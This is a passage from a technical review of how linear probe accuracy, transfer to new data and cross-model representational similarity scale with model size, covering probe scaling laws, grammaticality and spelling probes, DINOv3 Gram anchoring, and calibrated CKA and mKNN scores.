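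| 3B | 0.12 | 0.37 | 1,950 | 980 |
| 7B | 0.09 | 0.32 | 1,240 | 2,130 |
| 14B | 0.08 | 0.28 | 890 | 850 |
| 32B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 600 | 1,360 |
| 72B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 400 | 240 |

The label law fits much less closely than the size law. The 7B model needed over twice as many labels as the 3B model to get halfway to its floor, although the law predicts it would need fewer. The 72B model reached an error of 0.15 with about 790 labels, while the law predicts 0.21. Across all 70 measurements on this task, the typical deviation was 0.030 and the largest was 0.115.

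The square root is also approximate. Wu and Wei chose it because the separately fitted values fell as model size increased, with an exponent of 0.51 ± 0.15. When they let the exponent vary, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 in the other four families and from 0.12 to 0.40 on the other five Qwen2.5 tasks. Fixing it at one half barely changed the accuracy of their forecasts, so it is a reasonable simplification, but the data don't establish that the exponent is one half.

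The last-token probe follows the same size law with different constants. Its error falls more gradually as labels are added, so its label law needs an extra constant for steepness. The probe does better than CC++ when labels are scarce and worse when they are plentiful. Laws fitted to the smaller Qwen2.5 models predicted that the two probes would be equally good on the 32B model at 9,300 labels, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100. How readable a property appears depends on the classifier and the number of labels as well as the model.

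### How much the slopes vary

On truth judgement, doubling the model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma-4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. Part of this spread comes from having so few model sizes in each family. Wu and Wei refitted the law to every run of adjacent Qwen2.5 sizes, and runs of only two sizes gave exponents from −0.08 to 0.57. The estimates settled only once the largest model in a run was about ten times the size of the smallest. The largest Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 models are only about four times the size of the smallest, and the slopes for these families are within the range that Qwen2.5 alone produces over similar spans. The slopes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are steeper than any in that range, so at least some of the differences between families are probably real.

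The slope also depends on the task, as the constants for the CC++ probe on Qwen2.5 show.

| Task | Predicted floor at 1B | Change in floor per doubling of size | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | × 0.75 | 112 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | × 0.75 | 1,326 |
| Truth | 0.147 | × 0.86 | 3,427 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | × 0.87 | 2,135 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | × 0.88 | 111 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | × 0.89 | 2,388 |

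The general harm and jailbreak examples use largely the same requests, but their fitted constants are very different. At 72 billion parameters, the fitted curves give an error of about 0.009 for bare requests (general harm) and 0.071 for wrapped ones (jailbreak). One reason is that a fifth of the jailbreak examples encode the request, for instance by replacing letters with digits. Evidently, "harmfulness" does not become more readable with size at a single rate.

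The size law fits policy violation less well than the other tasks, with models deviating from the curve by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.005 to 0.010. Wu and Wei suspect noisy labels, because this dataset mixes human votes, listed categories and language model judgements. If some labels are wrong, part of the error should remain however large the model is. The size law has no term for this remaining error, so it implies that the error falls to zero in a large enough model, and a handful of sizes is too few to show where that stops being true.

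Some of the improvement on truth judgement may come from larger models knowing more of the facts. The statements cover many obscure people and places, and if a model never learned where someone was born, its activations can't show whether a stated birthplace is correct. The sycophancy dataset is meant to hold knowledge constant by including only facts for which a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model correctly judged both the true and the false version. The error on this dataset still fell with size, even faster than on truth judgement. But only about an eighth of the truth pairs passed the filter, and random answers would pass a quarter. Many of the facts may therefore have passed by luck, so differences in knowledge could still explain part of the trend.

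### Forecasting larger models

To test the laws, Wu and Wei fitted them to at least three of a family's smallest models and predicted the error of the next size up. Of the 72 predictions at the largest number of labels, 72 per cent were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97 per cent were within 0.05. When the predictions came from a straight line through the two largest models in the fit, 54 per cent were within 0.02.

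A tolerance of 0.02 is generous when the errors are this small. The measured error for Qwen2.5-72B on truth was 0.056, so any prediction from 0.036 to 0.076 would count as correct. On the fitted curve, the ends of that range correspond to models of about 670 billion and 21 billion parameters. The median miss was smaller than the tolerance, at 0.011.

The forecasts were less accurate away from the largest number of labels. Over whole learning curves, 47 per cent were within 0.02 of the measured value. For CC++, the figure was 46 per cent when models up to 7B were used to predict the 32B and 72B models. Even rough forecasts can be useful for planning. In 45 cases where either more labels or a larger model was clearly the cheaper way to reach a target error, the laws correctly predicted which in 33. A rule of moving to a larger model once the learning curve flattened was right in 26.

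Wu and Wei acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from base models, while deployed monitors read models that have been trained further. They also probed the assistant versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models, but only with the last-token probe on truth and up to 100,000 labels. The error was lower than for the base models at every size, and the exponent was 0.30 rather than 0.27. It is unclear which parameter count the law should use for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The measured errors corresponded to a size between the active and total parameter counts.

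### Parameters, width and training

This law in parameter count may partly or wholly reflect width, because larger models are also wider and Wu and Wei's data barely distinguish the two. They fitted all the families together, leaving out one model at a time and predicting its error from the rest. For CC++ across the six tasks, predictions of the logarithm of the error were typically off by 0.216 using parameters and 0.219 using width. On truth alone, width did better, at 0.156 compared with 0.187 for parameters.

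Depth is a less likely explanation. CC++ reads every layer, so it has more information available in a deeper model, but the study includes three pairs of models that differ in size and have the same number of layers. In these pairs, the CC++ error was on average about 30 per cent lower in the larger model, almost exactly as the size law predicts.

Probe error also fell during training across intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-3, and Wu and Wei suggest that a complete law would include both model size and training length. Model families also differ in their training data, which could explain some of the differences in their slopes.

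### Grammaticality in 25 models

A very different kind of probe experiment, on much smaller models, supports the same conclusion. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained mass-mean probes on 1,600 sentences from a collection of examples in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. They then tested the probes on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 datasets that each target one kind of grammatical contrast.

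A probe counted as successful on a dataset if its accuracy was at least 5 percentage points higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels and the difference was statistically significant. Probes of Pythia-14m succeeded on nine datasets (13.4 per cent), and probes of Qwen3-14B succeeded on 63 (94.0 per cent). Model size was the best predictor of the success rate.

These percentages count datasets that pass a threshold, so they can make a gradual improvement look dramatic. If accuracy on many datasets rose from 54 to 56 per cent while the shuffled probes stayed at 50, all of them would go from failing to passing. Accuracy was modest even in strong models. In a related experiment on the five models with the clearest signals, the probes classified English sentences with an average accuracy of 66.6 per cent.

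The small models could also tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than their probe results suggest. All 25 models, including Pythia-14m, gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability more often than chance. When Li and Kim also compared the probe's scores within each pair, the probe did up to 13.4 percentage points worse than the probabilities in small models, but up to 6.9 points better in some large ones. Since the small models already had some of this ability, at least part of the trend seems to reflect a change in how easily a single direction separates the sentences.

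The probes weren't just detecting improbable text. Li and Kim retrained them on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which would lower the accuracy of a probe that relied on probability. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

### Whether choosing the best layer creates the trend

Researchers often train a probe at several layers and report the best result. This can create a false trend, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and deeper models have more layers to choose from.

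Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured the size of this effect in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using probes for properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter. They probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, whatever its depth. They also divided the words into three groups and chose the layer for each group by accuracy on the other two. Taking the best layer instead would have raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, and the gain was no greater in deeper models. The scale trends they report are between 0.09 and 0.19 in accuracy for each tenfold increase in parameters, so the effect of layer choice is too small to explain them. The check isn't perfect, because the probes used to choose a layer were trained partly on the words they were then tested on.

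This problem affects the other two studies less. Li and Kim read only the final layer, so they did not have to choose one, but a small model might separate the sentences better in a middle layer, which their design would miss. Wu and Wei's last-token probe does use a selected layer, but the candidates are at the same relative depths in every model size within a family. CC++ reads all the layers at once.

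The position where a researcher reads the activations can greatly affect the results, even when selection doesn't inflate the scores. Acharya and colleagues probed each word's own tokens in a sentence that didn't ask about the word, then probed the final token of a prompt that asked for one of the word's properties, such as its last letter. The word's own tokens encoded its first, last and most frequent letters in all 16 models, with no reliable change across sizes. At the end of the prompt, asking the question made these properties more readable, and for four tasks, including finding the last letter, this effect grew with model size. It grew only in the second half of the network, and in the first quarter it didn't change with size.

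The readability of a word's last letter increases with scale at one point in the network and hardly changes at another. A scaling law for it would need to specify the token, the layers and the prompt, much as Lee and colleagues recommend for claims about linearity.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough weights can memorize its training data, and probes on larger models have more weights because the activation vectors are longer. The standard check is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

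Suppose a probe of a small model scores 80 per cent on the real task and 55 per cent on the control task, while a probe of a large model scores 90 and 75. Accuracy on the real task has risen by 10 points, but selectivity, the gap between the two scores, has fallen from 25 points to 15. The higher accuracy would be weak evidence that the property had become more readable.

Memorization can greatly inflate a probe's accuracy. In an early version of their experiment, Acharya and colleagues used only about 100 words, some of which appeared in both the training and the test examples. A probe of Qwen3-8B identified each word's most frequent letter with perfect accuracy. When they tested it on words absent from training, accuracy fell to 0.358, barely above the 0.309 it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. With a vocabulary of 6,000 words and no overlap, accuracy was 0.845,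 so the small experiment had overstated accuracy when words overlapped and understated it when they did not.

Acharya and colleagues call control tasks central to interpreting probes, but they did not run one with random labels. Instead, they tested each probe on new words and compared it with a classifier that saw only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contained. That comparison changed some of their conclusions. In their original letter-counting task, longer words tended to have higher counts, and the probes beat the simple classifier in only two of the 16 models. After they redesigned the task to remove such shortcuts, the probes beat it in 14.

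Li and Kim used shuffled labels, which are a different check from a control task. Shuffling assigns labels to the training sentences at random, so the probe learns nothing that carries over to the test sentences, and its accuracy there is what we'd expect by chance. A control task measures memorization by keeping its arbitrary labels consistent between training and test. Wu and Wei guard against memorization mainly by keeping related examples on the same side of the train-test split. In the truth dataset, for example, the test statements use relations that don't appear in the training set. Their larger models also needed fewer labels even though the probes had more weights, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if memorization caused the trend.

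### What a falling error leaves open

These checks don't test whether the same direction persists as models grow, because each model gets a newly trained probe. The error would fall just as smoothly if each model encoded truth along a direction unrelated to those in the other models, as the invented models A and B did in the opening section.

A successful probe needn't correspond to a single feature either, as the invented model C showed. Wu and Wei included new relations in the test set, which makes a patchwork of very specific features less likely, but the probe could still fail on other kinds of unfamiliar data. CC++ adds up evidence from every layer, so a low CC++ error shows that the information is linearly readable from the network as a whole, but it doesn't show that any one layer has a direction for it.

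A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent. The information might be at another token, or in a form that a linear classifier can't read. So it is risky to take a high probe error in a small model as a sign that the feature is missing, especially given the grammaticality results for Pythia-14m.

Readability also does not show that a model uses the information. In the three smallest models that Acharya and colleagues tested, the probe for a word's last letter was 42 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. In the three largest, the gap was about one point. The smaller gap may not mean that larger models make better use of what they encode, because the probe was already at 99 to 100 per cent in the largest models, which left little room for a large gap. On a scale that corrects for this ceiling, the trend was no longer statistically significant. Small models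 may also have struggled with the answer format, and the probe had hundreds of labelled examples while the models had three.

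## Transfer to new tasks and unfamiliar data

Wu and Wei tested each probe on examples built the same way as its training examples, so their laws don't measure how well the same representations would serve other tasks or data. Researchers study that question as transfer, which means using what a network learned from one task or dataset (upstream) on another (downstream). Some fine-tune the network by continuing to train all its weights on the new task. Others freeze it and train only a small classifier on its activations. Fine-tuning changes the representation, so the frozen test is the better measure of what the network had already learned.

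### Pretraining measured in fine-tuning data

One way to put a value on pretraining is to work out how much fine-tuning data it replaces. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some transformers on Python code from scratch, and others on ordinary text first and then on Python. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted the formula

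D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters. Pretraining is therefore equivalent to about 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues give a ratio of about 1,000 for the same case from the measured curves, so the formula can be off by a factor of two for an individual model.

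Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4, about as much as collecting 100 times more Python would. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages, k and α changed but β stayed at 0.38. With the new constants, D_T in the example above is about 546 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that β depends on the architecture and the target data, and α on how close the pretraining data is to the target data, but they tested only one target, Python.

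The law holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce. With plenty of Python data, the smallest pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch and never caught up. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because the pretrained weights seemed too rigid to adapt to new data. They didn't investigate whether better training settings would have prevented it.

Their formula also leaves out the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) added it in experiments on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a loss of the form

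L = (A·p^(−a) + G) · f^(−b) + E

where p is the number of pretraining tokens, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data. As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and only G, the transfer gap, is left. Beyond that point more pretraining on the same kind of text no longer helps, and only more fine-tuning data lowers the loss.

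Both laws describe how quickly a network adapts, but they don't describe its features. A pretrained network could need less Python training data because it already had useful features, or because its weights were a better starting point for learning new ones.

### Where accuracy on new tasks levels off

Early work on images used the frozen test. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion labelled images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They then froze each model and trained a linear classifier on ten images from each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The error of the best model at each computing budget, C, followed

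E = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c

The constant c is the lowest error the formula predicts, and d keeps the predicted error from growing indefinitely at small budgets, since even a model that always guesses the most common category is sometimes right.

Too small a model, too little data or too little training time can each limit performance. One large model's error fell no lower than 27 per cent with 30 million training images, but reached 19 per cent with more. The smallest model's error was the same regardless of how many images it was trained on.

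The floor could come from wrong or ambiguous test labels rather than from the representation, as it could in Wu and Wei's policy-violation data. Zhai and colleagues saw the floor they found as supporting the idea that ImageNet has a performance ceiling.

Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, found evidence that this is not the whole explanation. They compared the upstream accuracy of more than 4,800 image models, most of which other researchers had trained for other purposes, with the models' accuracy on more than 20 downstream tasks. Downstream accuracy rose with upstream accuracy and then levelled off. On many tasks, the fitted curves predicted downstream accuracy well below 100 per cent even for a model with perfect upstream accuracy. The height of the plateau on the same downstream task also depended on which of two datasets the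 models had learned from. Bad labels in the downstream test would not explain that difference, because they would have limited both groups equally.

An earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues found a linear relation between upstream and downstream accuracy on a suitably transformed scale. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the study covered too narrow a range of accuracies to show the curve flattening. They estimated the height of the plateau by extrapolating to an upstream accuracy that no model reached, so the exact height is uncertain, but several tasks had already stopped improving within the measured range.

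Among models with similar upstream accuracy, the one that did best on one downstream task could also do much worse than the best model on another task. When Abnar and colleagues penalized large weights more heavily in the final layer, which assigns the upstream labels, upstream accuracy fell but accuracy on related downstream tasks rose. Their explanation is that information otherwise stored in the final layer moved into the layers below, where a new classifier could use it. Zhai and colleagues saw the same effect and made the heavier penalty part of their training method.

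These results all come from models trained to predict human or automatic labels. Such training does little to preserve visual detail that doesn't help name the category, so the labels are a plausible cause of the plateau.

### Image-level and patch-level quality in DINOv3

More recent vision models often learn without category labels. The power law still applies to models that learn from images and text together. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fitted a version of it to them, with a similar correction for small budgets. But representations learned without labels have not improved for every purpose at once.

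Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a 6.7-billion-parameter vision transformer at Meta on about 1.7 billion selected web images and some smaller datasets. The model produces one vector for the whole image and one for each patch. One self-supervised objective, at the image level, trains it to give similar vectors to different crops of the same image. A second, patch-level objective called iBOT hides some patches and trains the model to predict the representations that a slowly updated copy of itself produces for them.

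Siméoni and colleagues tracked quality during training by fitting linear classifiers to the model's frozen vectors. ImageNet accuracy, measured on the whole-image vector, rose throughout. Segmentation, in which a classifier uses each patch's vector to identify the kind of object the patch belongs to, improved for about 200,000 training steps and then got worse, eventually falling below its early level. The same decline occurred in a smaller model with 1.1 billion parameters, but segmentation did not fall below its early level.

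The patch vectors became less local during training, even as ImageNet accuracy steadily improved. Early on, a patch was similar mainly to other patches of the same object or surface. By 600,000 steps, it was also similar to many irrelevant patches, and patch vectors in general were moving closer to the whole-image vector.

The proposed remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the model with an earlier checkpoint of itself. Let X be a table with one row for each patch, containing that patch's vector scaled to length 1. Multiplying X by its own transpose gives the Gram matrix, which holds the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 patches, so the matrix has 65,536 entries. The added loss is the sum of squared differences between the current model's matrix and the earlier model's:

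L_Gram = ‖X_S·X_Sᵀ − X_G·X_Gᵀ‖²

where S marks the model in training and G the earlier one. Rotating all the patch vectors together leaves the matrix unchanged, so the loss preserves the arrangement of patches but not the directions that encode particular features. The invented models A and B from the opening section, whose representations differ by a rotation, would have a Gram loss of zero.

Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after a million training steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. They got a further gain by running the earlier model on each image at double the resolution and then averaging its patch vectors down to the original grid.

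| Training after the first million steps | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score on ADE20k | Depth error on NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchoring | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Anchoring, same resolution | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Anchoring, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |

The segmentation score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover, averaged over categories. It rose by 5.4 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.2. Anchors from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well, but an anchor from a million steps did harm because its patch vectors had already degraded. *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, also takes its anchor from before the decline.

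The repair took only 10,000 steps, 1 per cent of the preceding training, which suggests that the network had not lost local information altogether. It may have kept the information in earlier layers, although the anchor also supplies some of it directly.

It's less clear how much of the decline is due to size. Siméoni and colleagues saw it in long training runs of models with more than about 300 million parameters. They didn't see it in smaller models that learned from the finished 6.7-billion-parameter model, but those models also had a fixed teacher. Web-DINO, an independent 7-billion-parameter model, did well on image-level tasks but scored only 42.7 for segmentation on ADE20k, compared with 49.5 for the much smaller DINOv2. Web-DINO also learned from less carefully selected images, so this comparison doesn't isolate size either.

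### The patch objective at four model sizes

In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a smaller but better controlled experiment. They trained vision transformers of four sizes (Small, Base, Large and Huge) on ImageNet, each with and without iBOT, and kept the other settings the same. iBOT improved classification, segmentation and object detection at every size.

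They then measured two kinds of local information in the patch vectors, appearance and correspondence. To measure appearance, they tested how well a linear decoder could recover a patch's colours, edges and texture. To measure correspondence, they enlarged a small crop of an image and checked whether each patch's closest match in the full image lay inside the cropped region.

In the two smaller models, iBOT largely preserved information about appearance, including colour and texture, but made patches harder to match. With crops covering a tenth of the image, final-layer matching accuracy fell by 11.8 percentage points in Small and 16.9 in Base. In the two larger models, matching accuracy rose by 3.3 and 4.0 points, but all six measures of appearance got worse in the final layer.

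Segmentation revealed the problem in DINOv3, but it would not have revealed either drawback here, because it improved at every model size. A patch vector can be excellent for recognizing part of a building but poor for telling one window from the next. These comparisons show what iBOT changed at each size, but not whether large models have worse local information than small ones overall. ImageNet is also far smaller than the dataset used for DINOv3, so the pattern may differ in models trained at that scale.

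Gram anchoring did not reliably restore both properties. In the Base model, anchoring to an earlier iBOT checkpoint raised matching accuracy from 24.8 to 30.1 per cent, and anchoring to a model trained without iBOT raised it to 40.8. In the Large model, the anchor trained without iBOT improved all six appearance measures but reduced matching accuracy. Weng and colleagues suggest that an anchor passes on whatever its own similarities preserve.

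### Probes tested on other datasets

A common test of transfer in language models is to train a probe on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on one set of simple true and false statements also worked on others, and concluded that language models represent truth linearly once they are large enough. Li and Kim's grammaticality probes also transferred to far more test datasets in large models than in small ones.

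Larger models brought much less benefit in a study of language learners' essays. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, with each essay rated on the European scale of language proficiency from A1 (beginner) to C2. They trained five kinds of probe, three linear and two non-linear, on the internal layers of seven embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. The models had 0.3 to 8 billion parameters.

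Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when predictions match the ratings perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. It penalizes an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one. The average score was 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same nine collections. When they held out a whole collection for testing, the reported average was 0.379, though the results they list for each model average about 0.36.

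A baseline predictor trained only on essay length, average sentence length and average word length scored 0.446 on the mixed collections and 0.336 on held-out ones. The probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.14 to 0.04 or less.

Three of the embedding models are from the Qwen3 family, so they give the cleanest comparison of sizes. The scores below are averages over probe types, and the last row leaves out the linear regression probe.

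| Test | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections, best layer | 0.684 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| Held-out collection, best layer | 0.427 | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| Held-out collection, average of layers | 0.384 | 0.372 | 0.352 |
| Same, without linear regression | 0.380 | 0.384 | 0.379 |

At the best layer, transfer improves slightly from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters but not beyond that. Part of this gain could come from choosing the best layer. Averaged over layers, transfer seems to get worse with size only because of linear regression, and the other four probes show no trend.

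The problem with linear regression may come from the probe rather than from the larger models. Qwen3-8B's activation vector has 4,096 entries, compared with only 1,024 for the 0.6B model, and each probe in the held-out test was trained on about 4,700 to 5,800 essays. With 4,096 weights, a linear regression can nearly memorize that many essays unless it is regularized.

Across model families, size was a poor guide to transfer. E5-Large, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the best average on held-out collections, 0.481 at the best layer, but it scored 55.1 on a broad benchmark of embedding tasks, well below Qwen3-8B's 70.6. As in the image experiments of Abnar and colleagues, the best model on a general measure was not the best for this task.

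### What a failed transfer can mean

Probes could score well on these essay collections without measuring proficiency. About 96 per cent of the Italian essays were at level A2 or B1, while 76 per cent of those in one English collection were at B2 or above. A probe could therefore predict the level well from the language or topic alone, but those predictions would be useless on a new collection. Language and topic might well be easier to decode from larger models, so probe scores on familiar data could rise with model size even if proficiency became no easier to decode.

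A probe can fail to transfer, however, even when the information is present. In the invented model C from the opening section, a probe trained only on geography would use the first number and give both arithmetic statements a score of zero, so it would fail completely where a probe trained on arithmetic would succeed. In model A, the geography probe would work on arithmetic unchanged. If a transferred probe fails but a new one trained on the target dataset works, the information is readable there, but not along the direction that the old probe learned.

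Testing for a trend with model size requires making this comparison at several sizes. If the transferred probes catch up with the new ones as models grow, and simple predictors such as text length don't explain the improvement, the larger models probably have a more general representation. If scores rise only on familiar data, the probes may just be relying on more of that dataset's quirks.

Even this wouldn't settle the essay study, because its labels may not mean the same thing in every collection. Some collections averaged three raters' judgements, one used the level of the student's course, and another converted a ranking of essays into levels. A model could represent proficiency well and still disagree with the labels in a collection that was graded more strictly. Having the same raters grade a sample of essays from all nine collections would show how much of the failure comes from the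 labels.

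## Comparisons of whole representations between models

A probe measures one labelled property of one model. Researchers can also compare two models without labels by checking whether inputs that are close together in one model's activation space are also close together in the other's. This gives a single score for the two models on a set of test inputs. Between 2024 and 2026, four teams used such scores to test whether models become more alike as they improve. They reached conflicting conclusions about largely the same models, and a fifth team then tried to explain the disagreement.

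### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data with different objectives. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either would recover the same structure.

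Huh and colleagues give three reasons why larger and more general models should have more similar representations. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, so broad training leaves fewer options. If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to reach it, given enough data. The condition about data is important, as the "block structure" in networks with too little data for their capacity showed. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and they expect this tendency to get stronger with size.

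Huh and colleagues also derive convergence for an idealized world of discrete events, in which a camera and a writer each record every event without losing information. They consider contrastive learners, which are models trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the inner products of such a model's vectors equal the observations' pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If two events occur together four times as often as chance, so do their photographs and their descriptions, and a model trained on either learns a similarity of log 4, plus the constant, for that pair. Real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation doesn't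 strictly cover such cases.

In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through a vision model and the images' captions through a language model. For each image, they found the ten other images closest to it in the vision model's representation, did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many image-caption pairs were on both lists. They repeated this for every combination of layers from the two models and reported the highest score.

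The better a language model predicted web text, the more similar its representations were to those of vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. The representations of better vision models were also more similar to those of language models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, representations were more similar among models that did well on many tasks than among models that did badly.

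The trend was clear, but agreement was low. The score reached only 0.16, meaning the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each image's ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

### How CKA and mKNN work

The score in that experiment is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN. If N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in model A, then for n inputs

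mKNN = (1/nk) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

The other common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). To calculate its linear version, a researcher subtracts the average activation vector from every vector in model A, and then makes a table, K_A, of the inner products between all pairs of inputs. K_B is the same table for model B. The score is

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ · ‖K_B‖)

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K_A‖ is the square root of ⟨K_A, K_A⟩. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

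The invented models from the opening section are small enough to calculate by hand. Their vectors already average zero.

| Pair of statements | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any statement with itself | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Paris in France, Paris in Peru | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Paris in France, 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris in France, 2 + 2 = 5 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Paris in Peru, 2 + 2 = 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
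| Paris in Peru, 2 + 2 = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 2 = 5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Models A and B have identical tables, so their CKA is 1. For A and C, only the four entries that pair a statement with itself contribute, and they add up to 8. Dividing by the product of the norms, √32 × √8 = 16, gives a CKA of 0.5. The mKNN for k = 2 is also 0.5, because each statement has one of its two nearest neighbors in common between the two models. For example, the two statements closest to "Paris is in France" are "Paris is in Peru" and "2 + 2 = 4" in model A, and the two arithmetic statements in model C.

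A score of 0.5 is below chance here. If we shuffle model C's statements before comparing, 8 of the 24 possible orders give a CKA of 1 and the other 16 give 0.5, for an average of 0.67. The average mKNN is also 0.67, because each statement's two nearest neighbours come from only three candidates.

Changing the distances between a model's representations without changing their order leaves mKNN the same but can lower CKA. CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions in which the activations vary most. If two models share two directions, and the first has ten times the variance of the second in both models, the first counts 100 times as much.

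### How width and depth inflate the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that chance similarity grows with model size. It wouldn't affect the hypothesis if it were the same for every model. Two unrelated representations, each with d independent coordinates of equal variance (scaled to 1), have d² pairs of coordinates, one from each model. When they are measured on n inputs, each pair has a small accidental covariance whose square averages about 1/n, so the squares add up to about d²/n. CKA divides this total by a term proportional to d, so chance CKA is roughly d/n when n is much larger than d.

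Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all possible shufflings:

chance CKA = √(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1)

P is the effective dimension of a representation. It equals the number of directions in which the activations vary if they vary equally in all of them, and is smaller if most of the variation is in a few directions. Models A and C both have an effective dimension of 2, so the formula gives 2/3, as the shuffling did. With 1,024 inputs, chance CKA is 0.05 for two representations with an effective dimension of 50, and 0.20 for two with an effective dimension of 200. A trend in CKA could therefore appear just because larger models' representations have more effective dimensions. Chance mKNN is k/(n − 1), about 0.01 in the Wikipedia experiment, and doesn't depend on width.

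Depth adds a second problem, which also arises when researchers choose the best layer for a probe. Comparing a 12-layer vision model with a 24-layer language model gives 288 pairs of layers, and comparing it with an 80-layer model gives 960. The highest of 960 noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of 288. Gröger and colleagues derive an upper bound on this inflation that is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so the bound is only 10 per cent larger for 960 pairs than for 288. But deeper models are usually wider as well, so the two effects add up.

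### Calibration with shuffled captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring what the whole procedure gives when there is nothing to find. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, using the same reassignment at every layer, recalculate the score for every pair of layers, and record the highest. They repeat this 200 times. The threshold, τ, is the value that about 5 per cent of the scores exceed. If s is the score with the correct captions, the calibrated score is

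(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below the threshold. A perfect score is still 1 after calibration, and a score no better than chance becomes zero. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.29.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. Raw CKA rose with the language model's capability, but calibration removed most of this trend. Calibration hardly changed the mKNN results.

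| Similarity score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (mismatch after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

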